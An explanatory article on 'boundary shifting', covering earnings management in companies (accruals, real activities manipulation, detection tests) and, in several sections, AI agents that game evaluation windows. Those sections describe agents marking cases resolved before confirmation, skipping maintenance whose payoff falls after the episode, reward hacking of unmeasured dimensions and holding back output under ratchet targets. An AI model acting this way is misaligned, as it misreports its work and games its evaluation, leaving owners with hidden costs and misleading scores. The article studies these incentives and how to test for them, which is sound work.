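# AI agents that time outcomes to fit their evaluation window

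## How an evaluation window rewards good timing

An evaluation window is the period whose outcomes count towards an agent's score. It may be a fiscal quarter for a company manager, or a training run or one pass through a benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare systems) for an AI agent. Boundary shifting means moving benefits into the window, or costs out of it, because of where the window ends. For example, a manager who ships January's order in December reports a better year and then a worse January, although the company has done no more business overall.

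Accounting researchers have studied this conduct in managers for about forty years. They call it earnings management, which means using accounting choices or business decisions to make reported profit reach a desired figure. Some companies respond with a holdback, which delays part of a manager's pay until later outcomes are known, or a clawback, which recovers pay if later evidence shows that the manager didn't earn it. AI developers now face a version of the same problem because they train agents on rewards added up over a limited period, then give them work, such as running a shop or maintaining software, whose consequences last longer.

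### Profit, cash and accruals

Profit is a period's revenue minus its costs, and it can differ a good deal from the cash that came in. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, explains in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) that an income statement shows whether a company made a profit, while a cash flow statement shows whether it generated cash. The difference between profit and cash flow consists of accruals, the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid in the period. If a firm delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts as December revenue. If the firm pays cash for a machine, it spreads the cost over the years of use, which accountants call depreciation.

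Accountants accept this complication because accrual accounting records the effects of a transaction in the period where they occur. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which underlies the accounting standards of much of the world, holds that this gives a better basis for judging performance than cash receipts and payments alone. But someone has to estimate which customers will pay and how long the machine will last, and that person often works for the manager whose performance the profit figure measures.

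### A shipment, a fee and a repair

Suppose a small maker of machine parts would earn a profit of $20,000 from October to December and another $20,000 from January to March if its manager didn't intervene. The manager gets a bonus if profit for the quarter ending on 31 December reaches $25,000. The manager can reach that target in several ways.

A customer has ordered parts for January at a price of 30, and the parts cost 20 to make. The manager ships them in December. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014), a firm books revenue when the customer obtains control of the goods, so the sale properly counts in December if the customer takes them then. The customer may want a discount, say 3, for taking the parts early.

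The firm has also finished a design job for a customer in financial difficulty. The fee is 8, and the firm has already booked the costs. The same standard lets the firm treat the deal as an ordinary sale only if payment is probable, so an honest manager would wait to book the fee until the money arrives in January. The manager instead declares payment probable and books the fee in December.

Finally, a machine needs a service in December that would cost 6. The manager skips it, and by March the wear has spread and the work costs 10.

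| What the manager does | Profit, Oct–Dec | Profit, Jan–Mar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Ships the January order in December, full price | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ships it in December with a discount of 3 | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Books the doubtful fee in December | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Skips the repair | 26 | 10 | 36 |

Every one of these earns the bonus, and none of them raises the total.

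Booking the fee early is accrual manipulation. It uses an estimate to change when the firm records an outcome, without changing what the business does. The customer pays on the same day either way. If the customer never pays, honest books show 20 in one quarter and 12 in the next, while the manager's books show 28 and then, after a write-off, 4. Both total 32, because an early entry takes from the next quarter whatever it adds to the current one.

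The early shipment and the skipped repair are real activities manipulation, which changes what the business does in order to alter the period's figures. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, distinguishes this from accrual manipulation, which has no direct cash consequences. Real activities manipulation can also do lasting damage, since customers who get a discount in December may come to expect one. It has to happen before the period ends, while accruals can be adjusted afterwards. A manager who finds on 31 December that profit has fallen short can still manipulate accruals by revising an estimate while closing the books, but it is too late to ship anything.

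Even correct accounts mostly don't show the skipped repair. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* include a furnace whose lining needs replacing every five years. After three years the firm records no liability for the next lining, because it could still decide to stop running the furnace. An airline that must by law overhaul its aircraft every three years also records no liability, because it could sell the aircraft first. Depreciation charges the wear to profit each year, but the decision to put off the work creates no entry of its own.

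The early shipment is also not fraud in the usual sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Earnings Management*, the accounting scholars Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner see an intent to distort in both fraud and earnings management, and distinguish them by whether the manager breaks accounting rules. The early shipment stays within the rules, but recording the fee breaks them if the manager does not believe that the customer will pay.

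This kind of timing also has a well-documented counterpart in corporate sales. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Under Armour, Inc* (2021), the sportswear company asked customers in six consecutive quarters from mid-2015 to accept early delivery of goods they had ordered for the following quarter. Moving about $408 million of orders this way allowed it to meet analysts' revenue estimates in all but the last of those quarters. The SEC faulted the company for not telling investors where the growth came from, but made no finding that it recorded the revenue wrongly. Under Armour settled without admitting or denying the findings.

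The quarterly amounts show that Under Armour gained little by pulling orders forward. It took $99 million out of the first quarter of 2016 to improve the end of 2015, but pulled only $17.5 million into that quarter from the next, leaving that quarter $81.5 million lower than if it had moved nothing. About $236 million of the $408 million came from other quarters among the six, so the total for the six quarters rose by only the $172 million taken from 2017 at the end. Customers also learned to ask for something in return. One got a 25% discount and an extra 30 days to pay in exchange for accepting another $6.7 million of goods.

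### The same moves by an AI agent

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to end, and the return is the sum of rewards that training tries to raise. The horizon is how far ahead the outcomes reach that count in that sum. In the simplest version, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) sets out, the agent maximises the expected value of

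G = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step that counts. Moving a reward from step 3 to step 4 changes nothing here. Moving a reward of 10 from step T+1 to step T adds the full 10, and if the hurry costs 3, the return still rises by 7. (Formal models, which the next section takes up, give the conditions under which such a move pays.)

The usual alternative is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ to the power k, with γ a little below one. Rewards then lose weight gradually instead of dropping to zero after T. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. At that γ, bringing a reward forward by one step increases its weight by only about 1%. But a cost 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight, so a discounting agent can neglect upkeep even without a fixed end date.

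An AI agent can make the same three moves as the parts maker. An agent that answers customer complaints, for example, might be scored each Friday on how many cases it has resolved. It can record an outcome early by marking a case as resolved before the customer has confirmed that the fix works. It can hurry an outcome by offering a refund on Friday to close a dispute that would have been settled without one on Monday. Or it can leave extra work for later by skipping the notes that whoever handles the customer's next complaint will need. Only an agent with some control over the record can record outcomes early. If a separate program computes the reward from the state of the environment, the agent is left with the other two moves, which are the equivalent of real activities manipulation.

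### Three kinds of window

AI agents meet evaluation windows in at least three places, and a shifted cost means something different in each.

Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever raised its score, so shifting the timing of outcomes can become a habit. The window can be longer than it seems. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the episode as people intuitively picture it from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. If a developer rewards a conversation based on whether the user comes back the next day, the window is at least a day long, even if the conversation took ten minutes.

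A benchmark run normally doesn't change the agent. The score is used to compare systems, and the instructions often tell the agent when the run will end. Developers usually discard the simulated world afterward, so unpaid bills and neglected machines affect nobody. Any harm would come from a buyer reading the score as a forecast of steady work and therefore expecting too much.

The review of a deployed agent is the window most like the manager's quarter. An owner looks at a month of results and decides whether to keep the agent, change it or give it more to do. The business continues after the review, so the owner bears any cost that the agent pushed past the end of the month. The same agent may go through all three windows, each of a different length, and a habit it learned in hour-long training episodes can show up in a monthly review.

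### Moving only the end

The test used throughout to tell shifting from ordinary good sense is whether the agent would choose differently if only the date on which scoring stops changed. Prices, the customer's wishes, the state of the machine and the agent's knowledge of all these stay the same.

Suppose the parts maker's quarter ended on 31 January. A January shipment would then count, so the manager would have no reason to hurry it. If the quarter ended on 31 March, skipping the repair would save 6 but cost 10 within the window, so the machine would get its service. If the order still went out in December whatever the closing date, there was some other reason, perhaps that the customer wanted the parts before the holidays. An Under Armour executive made a similar comparison about a customer that would not put the goods in its stores until February. According to the SEC order, the executive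 said that if the company were privately held, "we would not ship that product to them in December". This comparison removes the pressure from analysts instead of moving the date, but it identifies much the same cause.

The test matters because the acts alone are weak evidence of manipulation. Roychowdhury accepts that discounts and spending cuts are sometimes the best choice, and counts them as manipulation only when managers go further than their circumstances would normally justify in order to hit a target. *Real earnings management or “just business”* is part of newer research on whether the standard measures mistakenly flag efficient conduct. It identifies restructurings and expected sales growth as factors that help distinguish efficient conduct from manipulation.

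An AI agent that acts differently near a deadline isn't necessarily misbehaving. A bakery that will close for good on 31 December should not service its ovens that week. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a small grid with two goals of different worth. The agent that knew how much time was left learned to stay where it was when it could no longer reach a goal. They distinguish tasks that really end at the time limit from tasks where the limit is only a convenience of training. For the second kind, they propose adding, at the cut-off, an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. This estimate is one form of terminal value, which is credit at the end of a window for the assets, obligations and prospects that remain.

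In most simulations the world and the scoring stop at the same moment, which makes the moved-boundary test easy to misapply. Extending the run by a month will change even a sensible planner's purchases, because stock that would have gone to waste can now sell. That planner wasn't shifting costs out of the scored period, because the original run had no later period to shift them into. It is similarly unclear whether an AI agent that stopped purchasing on day 490 of a simulated business, a case discussed in a later section, was planning or shifting costs. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to keep the world running past the last scored day and vary only which days count.

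Boundary shifting, as defined here, doesn't require an intent to deceive, only that the end of the window explains the choice. Roychowdhury's definition of real activities manipulation, by contrast, includes a desire to mislead at least some stakeholders. The horizon effect in chess programs is an old example of boundary shifting without such intent. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may find a pointless move that delays the loss of a piece until just past the last position it examines, and so count the piece as saved. Searching further ahead doesn't cure this, as *Giraffe* (2015) points out, because there is always another horizon. The usual remedy is to extend the search past the limit along certain moves until it reaches a quiet position that the program can evaluate safely.

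A trained agent can learn to time outcomes to fit its evaluation window without planning ahead. Rewards after the training episode ends at step T don't count toward the return, so if maintenance lowers reward before T and raises it only afterward, training favours a policy that skips it. A test that changes the review date can miss this habit. If the agent learned to neglect maintenance in short episodes and doesn't know when its owner will review it, changing the date won't change its behaviour. To test for the habit, the experimenter would have to change when the training episodes end and retrain the agent.

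## Formal models of when shifting pays

Economists usually model this as a problem between a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, who does the work and knows things about it that the principal doesn't. The principal can reward only measured performance, and here the measurement stops at a set date. The agent gains by shifting a unit of benefit across that date when the extra reward exceeds what the agent loses by moving it. The models differ mainly in why the reward is higher on one side of the date.

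### A repair on the last day

Suppose a machine needs a repair on the last day of the window. The repair costs 4 and will save 10 afterwards by preventing breakdowns, so an owner who counts both amounts gains 6. An agent scored only on results inside the window skips the repair, because it would score −4 for doing it and 0 for leaving the machine alone.

Now let later savings count towards the score with a weight w. The repair changes the score by

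−4 + 10w,

which is zero when w is 0.4. So the agent does the repair once later savings carry a weight of at least 0.4 (assuming it does the repair when the two choices tie). In general, a repair that costs c and saves s needs a weight of at least c/s.

The weight could be the share of later savings that the principal credits at the end of the window, the chance that the agent will still be in the job when those savings arrive, or a discount factor. If γ is 0.99 per step, the weight drops below 0.4 after 91 steps, and an agent that discounts at that rate skips the repair if the savings take longer than that to arrive.

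A weight of 0.4 is enough for this repair but not for all worthwhile ones. For example, a repair that costs 4 and saves 8 needs a weight of 0.5. At 0.4, the agent skips any repair that saves less than 2.5 times its cost. The agent chooses correctly in every case only with a weight of 1, since a higher weight would lead it to do repairs that cost more than they save.

The later loss is often unlikely but very large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 is an average loss of 10, but in nearly every window nothing will go wrong and an agent that skips a repair will look better. Holmström (2016) makes this point about BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Slight delays in repairing faulty parts, especially in backup systems, may seem to carry so little risk that people under pressure accept them.

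### The same reward for every unit

Suppose the agent works through a series of windows and earns b per unit of output in each. Moving m units from the second window to the first adds bm to the first reward and takes bm from the second, so the agent gains nothing. If the move has any other downside for the agent, the agent ends up worse off than if it had left the output where it was.

This holds only if the two windows count equally. Let the rate be b₁ in this window and b₂ in the next, let δ be the weight the agent gives to rewards one window later, and let moving m units cost the agent km²/2 in effort. The agent then maximises b₁m − δb₂m − km²/2, and the best choice is

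m = (b₁ − δb₂)/k.

With equal rates, m is zero if there is no discounting, but the agent pulls forward a small amount, 0.05b/k, if δ is 0.95. At the end of the last window, b₂ is zero because nobody will score what follows, so the agent pulls forward b/k, twenty times as much. If the rate is due to rise, m can be negative, meaning that the agent holds output back.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) shows when a linear rule like this is also the best available. In the version Holmström describes in his lecture, a salesperson sees the sales so far in each period, chooses how hard to work, and then sells one unit or none. The principal pays at the end and can base the pay on the whole history. The best contract is a base amount plus the same bonus for each sale, so pay depends on total sales and not on when they happened.

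Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof assumes that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth and that effort has a monetary cost. Without the first assumption, a salesperson who had already earned a lot might respond differently to the same bonus in December than in January, and the principal would want to adjust for it. The salesperson in the model chooses only effort, not the date of a sale, so the theorem isn't strictly about shifting. But Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the many ways an agent can exploit complicated, nonlinear rules.

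Linear reward doesn't solve the repair problem if the savings never count toward the agent's measure, for example because they appear in another department's budget. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss production workers who earn a fixed amount per piece and therefore take too little care of the equipment. They suggest splitting the job where possible, so that one person is responsible for upkeep and another for output.

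A linear reward with no last window can also go wrong if the agent can inflate the total at someone else's expense. Ríos-Rull, Schroth and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent Manager Incentives and Capital Formation*, study a manager whose pay is proportional to all the company's payouts to shareholders over time. The manager is as patient as the shareholders and has the same information, but can't commit to issuing no new shares in future. Selling shares raises cash to pay out now at the expense of existing owners, and as a result the manager invests too little. In one calibration, payout-linked pay of about 1% of firm value leaves the company's capital about 9% below the efficient level. The problem disappears if pay depends on payouts per share, because issuing more shares then no longer increases the manager's reward.

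### A bonus for reaching a target

In this version of the model, a salesperson receives, instead of a commission, a bonus of 100 for any month with sales of at least 100 units. On the last day of the month, the salesperson knows the total so far and can move up to 10 units across the month-end in either direction, at no cost. Next month's sales, before any units are moved, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The chance of next month's bonus therefore starts at 50%, and each unit moved into that month raises it by 2.5 percentage points.

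| Sales this month | Best move | Expected bonuses over two months, no move | With the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Push 10 into next month | 50 | 75 |
| 95 | Pull 5 forward | 50 | 137.5 |
| 100 | None | 150 | 150 |
| 115 | Push 10 into next month | 150 | 175 |

A salesperson just below the target pulls sales forward from next month. When the target is out of reach, or already met with units to spare, extra sales this month earn nothing, so it is better to save them for next month. At 90 units the salesperson pulls 10 forward, but at 89 pushes 10 back. Shifting sales doesn't change the total in any row, and a flat commission per unit would give the salesperson no reason to do it.

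The bonus can also make very wasteful moves profitable for the salesperson. A salesperson at 95 can expect 137.5 in bonuses by pulling five units forward to reach the target, or 75 by giving up on this month and pushing ten into the next. Pulling sales forward therefore pays as long as it costs the salesperson less than 62.5. Holmström describes the two kinds of deferral and calls this sort of gaming common, citing among others Paul Healy's study of managers' bonuses, which is discussed in the next section.

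Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, find a similar pattern in a much richer model. Managers in the model set prices, and low prices today win customers who tend to stay. Managers also suffer a personal loss if profit falls short of analysts' forecasts. When profit is close to the forecast, they manipulate accruals and raise prices, which loses them future customers. When profit is well above or below the forecast, they cut prices to build a customer base that they can exploit in a later year.

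In that model the pressure is good for shareholders on balance. Managers like running large companies, so without a target they would set prices too low to grow the company. Errico and colleagues fitted the model to data on US companies from 2003 to 2019 and estimate that the pressure raises the average company's annual profit by 1.2% and its market value by $13.7 million. The estimate depends on the assumption that managers prefer growth in this way. Still, the model is a reasonable argument against assuming that a threshold always does the principal more harm than good, since the net effect depends on what the agent would do without one.

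Preventing only one form of manipulation can backfire. *Information versus Investment* estimates a dynamic model in which managers can both misreport profit and distort real investment. On average, they distort reported profit by 6.7% of sales. Disclosure rules could end the misreporting, but managers would then distort investment more, and average firm value would fall by 1%. The size of that effect is specific to companies, but any agent with both options could make the same substitution. An AI agent that can no longer prematurely mark cases as resolved may offer more unnecessary refunds instead.

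### Why a wise evaluator doesn't end it

An evaluator who understands all this can discount the results. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the agent may keep shifting outcomes when it no longer fools anyone.

In Stein's model a company's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only reported earnings and use them to forecast the future. Each year the manager can secretly bring forward an amount b from next year, at a cost of c(b) in next year's earnings. Each further unit costs more than the last, because the manager sacrifices the least profitable investments first. The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at the current price and keeps the rest. If r is the return that investors require, and α is the weight they put on this year's earnings when forecasting later ones,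 the manager brings earnings forward until

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r],

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last unit moved. If the manager sells no shares, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the best b is zero. It rises as the manager sells more, and as investors rely more on current earnings.

Suppose r is 10%, π is 10% and α is 0.2. The right-hand side is then about 1.47, so the manager turns down hidden investments that would return as much as 47%, even though any investment returning more than 10% is worth making. Suppose also that this point comes at b = 10, and that moving 10 units of earnings into the current year lowers the next year's earnings by 12.8. A company with natural earnings of 100 will report 100 + 10 − 12.8 = 97.2 each year. Investors know the pattern and reverse the adjustment to get 100, so the share price is right.

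If the manager stops shifting earnings for a year, the company reports 87.2. Investors still assume the usual inflation, so they infer natural earnings of 90 and lower their forecast by 2 for every later year, which takes 20 off the value of the company. For simplicity, the example treats the manager as owning the whole company. The manager loses 10 in current earnings and 2 on the shares sold, and gains 90% of the 12.8 saved next year, which is worth about 10.5 today. Stopping therefore costs the manager about 1.5. Everyone would do better if the manager never shifted earnings and investors never expected it, but if investors trusted the reports, the manager would gain by starting again.

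The argument requires that investors can't see the borrowing. They can easily see a new factory, but they can't easily separate extra spending on looking after clients from ordinary running costs. Stein also expects less pressure on young companies whose future is hard to predict from current earnings, because α is small for them.

In Stein's model, investors can reverse the inflation because they know exactly what the manager stands to gain. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* (2019) drops that assumption in a model with many periods, where investors know less than the manager for a long time. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020), Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues study an evaluator who must decide when to end a relationship with an agent. The agent can secretly give up some of its payoff to improve a noisy measure of its performance. In their model, expected performance often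 spikes before the relationship ends. More transparency can also leave the evaluator knowing less, because it changes how much the agent manipulates the measure.

For AI agents, Stein's trap matters most when a person interprets the results. An owner who assumes that every agent makes its figures look better before the monthly review will underrate one that doesn't. When a fixed program computes the reward, no one adjusts the results for expected shifting, so the simpler models above apply.

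### When good results raise the next target

Principals often base the next target on the last result. The agent then holds back, because a good result now makes later rewards harder to earn. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Raising next year's target in response to this year's performance can undo the protection that linear rewards offer. Suppose an agent earns b for each unit above target, each extra unit this year raises next year's target by half a unit, and the agent values next year's rewards at 0.9 of this year's. In the second-last year of the job, an extra unit earns b but lowers the following year's reward by 0.5b, which the agent values at 0.45b, leaving 0.55b. In the last year there is no later target to raise, so the unit earns the full b, worth 0.9b a year earlier. Holding a unit back until the last year gains the agent 0.35b, even though the rate per unit never changes.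 In the last year the incentive reverses, and the agent gains by pulling in whatever it can from the period after it leaves.

The ratchet also weakens the incentive to produce more. If the job never ended and the target moved halfway towards each year's result, an extra unit would be worth only about 0.18b to the agent after accounting for all the higher targets that followed. For each unit of nominal reward, the agent would shift less but also work much less.

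Pay data alone can't establish that an agent is holding back because of ratcheting. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation with no explicit ratchet in which chief executives' pay over time still resembles the pattern ratcheting produces. The pattern emerged from misaligned incentives without strategic manipulation.

A developer who makes tasks harder as an AI agent's scores improve creates a ratchet effect. If training counts each episode separately, the agent has no incentive to hold back, because the harder tasks don't affect its return for the current episode. It has that incentive only if its horizon spans several rounds of target-setting.

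### The repair in reinforcement learning

The return in reinforcement learning is linear in reward, but it usually lacks the protection of a linear commission. The commission worked because the same agent would also receive the next window's reward, and would lose in that window what it gained in the current one. An episode's return excludes any reward after the episode's last step, so for that return the end of every episode is a last boundary. In the repair example, the return is −4 with the repair and 0 without it.

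With a terminal value, the return becomes G + V(s), where G is the sum of rewards up to the last step, s is the state of the world at that point, and V(s) estimates the rewards that would follow. The repair lowers G by 4, so if V is 10 higher for a repaired machine than for a worn one, the repair adds 6 to the return. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any difference above 4 leads to the right choice. But someone has to make the estimate, and an agent that can influence V can again record benefits early.

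The length of the episode matters when the savings are spread out. Suppose the repair still costs 4 but now saves 1 at each of the next ten steps, and the agent must do it when the need arises or not at all. With no terminal value, an agent that knows how many steps remain does the repair if there are more than four and skips it if there are fewer, so its maintenance looks sound until the last few steps.

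An agent that can't tell how much time remains has to follow one rule throughout. If the need for a repair arises once per episode and is equally likely at every step, the repair saves 3.5 on average before the end of an eight-step episode, so training favours always skipping it. In a ten-step episode it saves 4.5, and training favours always doing it, even on the last step, where it can't improve the score. Two agents could therefore behave in opposite ways in the same long-running business because their training episodes differed by two steps. Changing the review date would not reveal the first agent's habit of skipping repairs.

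### Does "after the window" behave like any other unmeasured outcome?

Skipped repairs resemble a broader problem that AI researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting gaps in its evaluation without doing what its developer intended. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory to reward hacking. If their result covers outcomes after the evaluation window, boundary shifting is one case of a general rule.

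Wang and Huang describe the quality of an agent's work along N dimensions, such as accuracy or brevity, of which the evaluation covers only K. The principal values dimension i with a weight wᵢ. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and more effort on a dimension improves it with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, where rᵢ is the reward for it;
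- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's aims, which the agent may have partly absorbed in training. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. Suppose two dimensions have equal value, only one is measured, r equals w, and λ is 0.5. The agent then gives the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension, when an even split would be best.

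They also argue that tools make this worse, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. If a developer went from 10 tools to 20 and doubled the number of checks from 20 to 40, coverage would still fall from at most 36% to at most 19%.

The repair example seems to fit if we treat its cost as measured and its later savings as unmeasured. If r equals w, the cost keeps its full weight and the savings get a weight of 1 − λ, so the agent does the repair when 1 − λ is at least 0.4. This is the threshold derived at the start, but the weight now reflects how far the agent has taken on the owner's aims.

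Wang and Huang state that, when all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, the agent overinvests in any measured dimension whose reward exceeds its true value. This isn't always true, because another dimension may be even more over-rewarded. For example, if three dimensions each have a true value of 1, the first two have rewards of 1.2 and 5, and the third is unmeasured, then with λ at 0.5 and square-root returns the first gets about 12% of the effort. Its share would be a third if effort followed true value. So an agent with an inflated incentive for this month's sales might still neglect them for something with a higher reward. The proof that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort still holds.

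Pulling sales forward fits the model less well. Each dimension depends only on the effort put into it, and quality can't go below zero, so the worst an agent can do to an unmeasured dimension is ignore it. But a salesperson who ships January's order in December lowers January's sales, and Stein's manager gives up 12.8 next year to gain 10 now. To cover such cases, the model would need actions that raise one dimension by lowering another. It would also need more than one period, an extension that Wang and Huang leave to future work.

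Unlike most unmeasured outcomes, outcomes after the window can also become measurable by waiting. If nobody checks whether an agent's code is easy to read, waiting won't produce a measurement. A worn machine eventually breaks down, and the breakdown appears in a later window's results, although the owner may not connect it to the repair that the agent skipped. A principal can therefore cover more outcomes by scoring later, without inventing a new measure.

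The two accounts also predict different effects of delay. In Wang and Huang's model, every unmeasured benefit has the same discount of 1 − λ, whether it arrives a day or a year after the window closes. If the agent discounts by time instead, a saving that arrives the next day keeps nearly all its weight, and a much later one may keep almost none. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by holding the end of the window fixed and varying only when the repair's savings arrive.

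## Statistical tests on company accounts

Accounting researchers usually see only a company's published figures and can't rerun the year with a different closing date. So to look for earnings management, they estimate what the figures would have been without it and compare the estimate with what the company reported. Most of the errors in these tests come from the estimate.

### Accruals around bonus limits

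Many bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a lower limit, and the bonus stops rising once profit reaches an upper limit. Between the limits, a manager has a reason to raise this year's profit. Above the upper limit, or well below the lower one, the manager does better to save profit for a later year, like the salesperson in the previous section.

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) looked for this pattern in accruals. It calculates total accruals by subtracting a company's operating cash flow from its profit, and divides them by assets to make large and small companies comparable. It then compares average accruals for years below, between and above the limits. The test does not separate ordinary accruals from manipulated ones, so it works only if ordinary accruals are about the same in all three groups.

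Healy found that managers chose accruals that lowered profit when profit was below the lower limit or above the upper one. Later results were mixed, according to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*. In 1995, Holthausen and colleagues could not reproduce all of Healy's findings, and Gaver and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with managers smoothing profit between good and bad years instead of making bad years worse.

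These tests are hard to interpret partly because profit is cash flow plus accruals, so companies with low profit tend to have low accruals even if nobody manipulates anything. Accruals also tend to be low when cash flow is high. In Roychowdhury's sample of 21,758 company-years, accruals had a correlation of 0.57 with profit and −0.17 with cash flow. A researcher who sorts companies by either figure can therefore find low accruals at one end even if bonus plans have no effect.

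### Predicting normal accruals

A better test would allow for the accruals that a company's business normally produces. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, built one to study American companies seeking protection from foreign competition. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have harmed an industry, so managers have a reason to report low profits while it does so. The formula that researchers now call the Jones model is

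accruals/A = a(1/A) + b₁(ΔS/A) + b₂(PPE/A) + e,

where A is assets at the start of the year, ΔS is the change in sales, and PPE is property, plant and equipment. Growing sales usually raise accruals because customers owe the company more. Buildings and machines lower accruals through depreciation, which reduces profit without using cash. A regression chooses the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that fit the data best. The residual e is the part of accruals that the formula doesn't predict, and researchers treat it as a measure of manipulation, under the name of abnormal or discretionary accruals.

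Jones fitted the formula separately for each company. Accruals in the year the commission completed its investigation were lower than the formula predicted, as they would be if managers were holding profit down.

Later researchers have mostly fitted the formula across companies in the same industry and year. Roychowdhury's average estimates, which include a constant as well, give an idea of the result. For a company with assets of $1 billion, a $100 million rise in sales and $500 million of property, plant and equipment, normal accruals are

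−0.0311 − 0.3269/1000 + 0.0490 × 0.1 − 0.0600 × 0.5 = −0.0565

of assets, or about −$56 million. If the company reported accruals of −$36 million, its abnormal accruals would be about +$20 million, or 2% of assets.

The Jones model can miss a manager who inflates credit sales, because higher sales also raise the prediction of normal accruals. The modified Jones model deals with this by replacing ΔS with ΔS − ΔREC, where ΔREC is the increase in what customers owe. But this counts all growth in customer debts as abnormal, including the growth that normally comes with higher sales. *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) estimates that normal growth at $7 for a $100 rise in sales.

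### Low power and false alarms

Correcting for the $7 made almost no difference. In Dechow, Richardson and Tuna's data for 1988 to 2000, the modified model explained an average of 9.2% of the variation in accruals, and the corrected model explained 9.3%. Adding last year's accruals and next year's sales growth raised this to 20%. Even the best version therefore left about 80% of the variation in the residual, which mixes manipulation with legitimate differences between companies. Abnormal accruals from the modified model had a correlation of 0.93 with total accruals, so the regression removed little of what made Healy's measure unreliable.

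Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, tested the accrual models by adding known amounts of manipulation to real company accounts and counting how often each model detected it. The modified Jones model did best, but all the models had low power, so they usually missed manipulation of a plausible size, such as 1% or 2% of assets. They raised false alarms at about the expected rate in random samples, but too often among companies with extreme financial performance.

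Small manipulations are hard to detect because abnormal accruals vary widely even among honest companies. As a rough illustration, suppose their standard deviation is 8% of assets. Manipulation of 2% at any one company can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The average across 100 suspect companies has a standard error of 0.8%. If every one of them inflated profit by 1% of assets, a test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 companies, all manipulating by the same amount.

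Growth is a common source of bias in estimates of normal accruals, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias. A company that expects higher sales sensibly builds up stock, which raises its accruals. *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* (Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, 2017) found that Jones-type models applied to quarterly data don't adequately allow for this. The relation between growth and accruals isn't linear, so adding one growth term to the regression may not be enough.

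The models do better with large cases. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna ranked all company-years by abnormal accruals, including 48 cases in which the SEC alleged that a company had inflated its profit. Those cases fell in the top tenth more often than chance would suggest. The more elaborate models explained more of the variation in accruals but were no better at identifying these cases. A newer method, from Fiechter and Wallmeier's *Estimating discretionary accruals* (2026), estimates a company's true profitability from prior information and the company's earnings and cash flow, then derives normal accruals from that estimate.

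### The missing small losses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked at how profits are distributed across many companies, which doesn't require estimating normal accruals. If managers avoid reporting losses, fewer companies than expected should report small losses, and more than expected should report small profits.

To run the test, a researcher divides each company's profit by its size, sorts the results into narrow intervals and counts the companies in each. If the distribution is smooth, the count in an interval should be close to the average of its two neighbours. The test statistic is

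z = (n₀ − (n₋ + n₊)/2) / s,

where n₀ is the count in the interval, n₋ and n₊ are the counts on either side, and s is the standard deviation of the difference that chance would produce. Suppose that, among 10,000 companies, 300 report a small loss, 600 report a small profit and 400 fall in the next interval down. Smoothness predicts 500 small losses, so 200 are missing. Here s is about 23, which makes the gap nearly nine standard deviations wide. The 200 isn't a count of the companies that moved, since each one that crossed zero also raised the small-profit count used in the comparison.

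Burgstahler and Dichev found that companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in profit from one year to the next, and unusually many small increases. Their test covers accrual manipulation and real activities manipulation together, because both change total profit, but it doesn't identify which companies did either.

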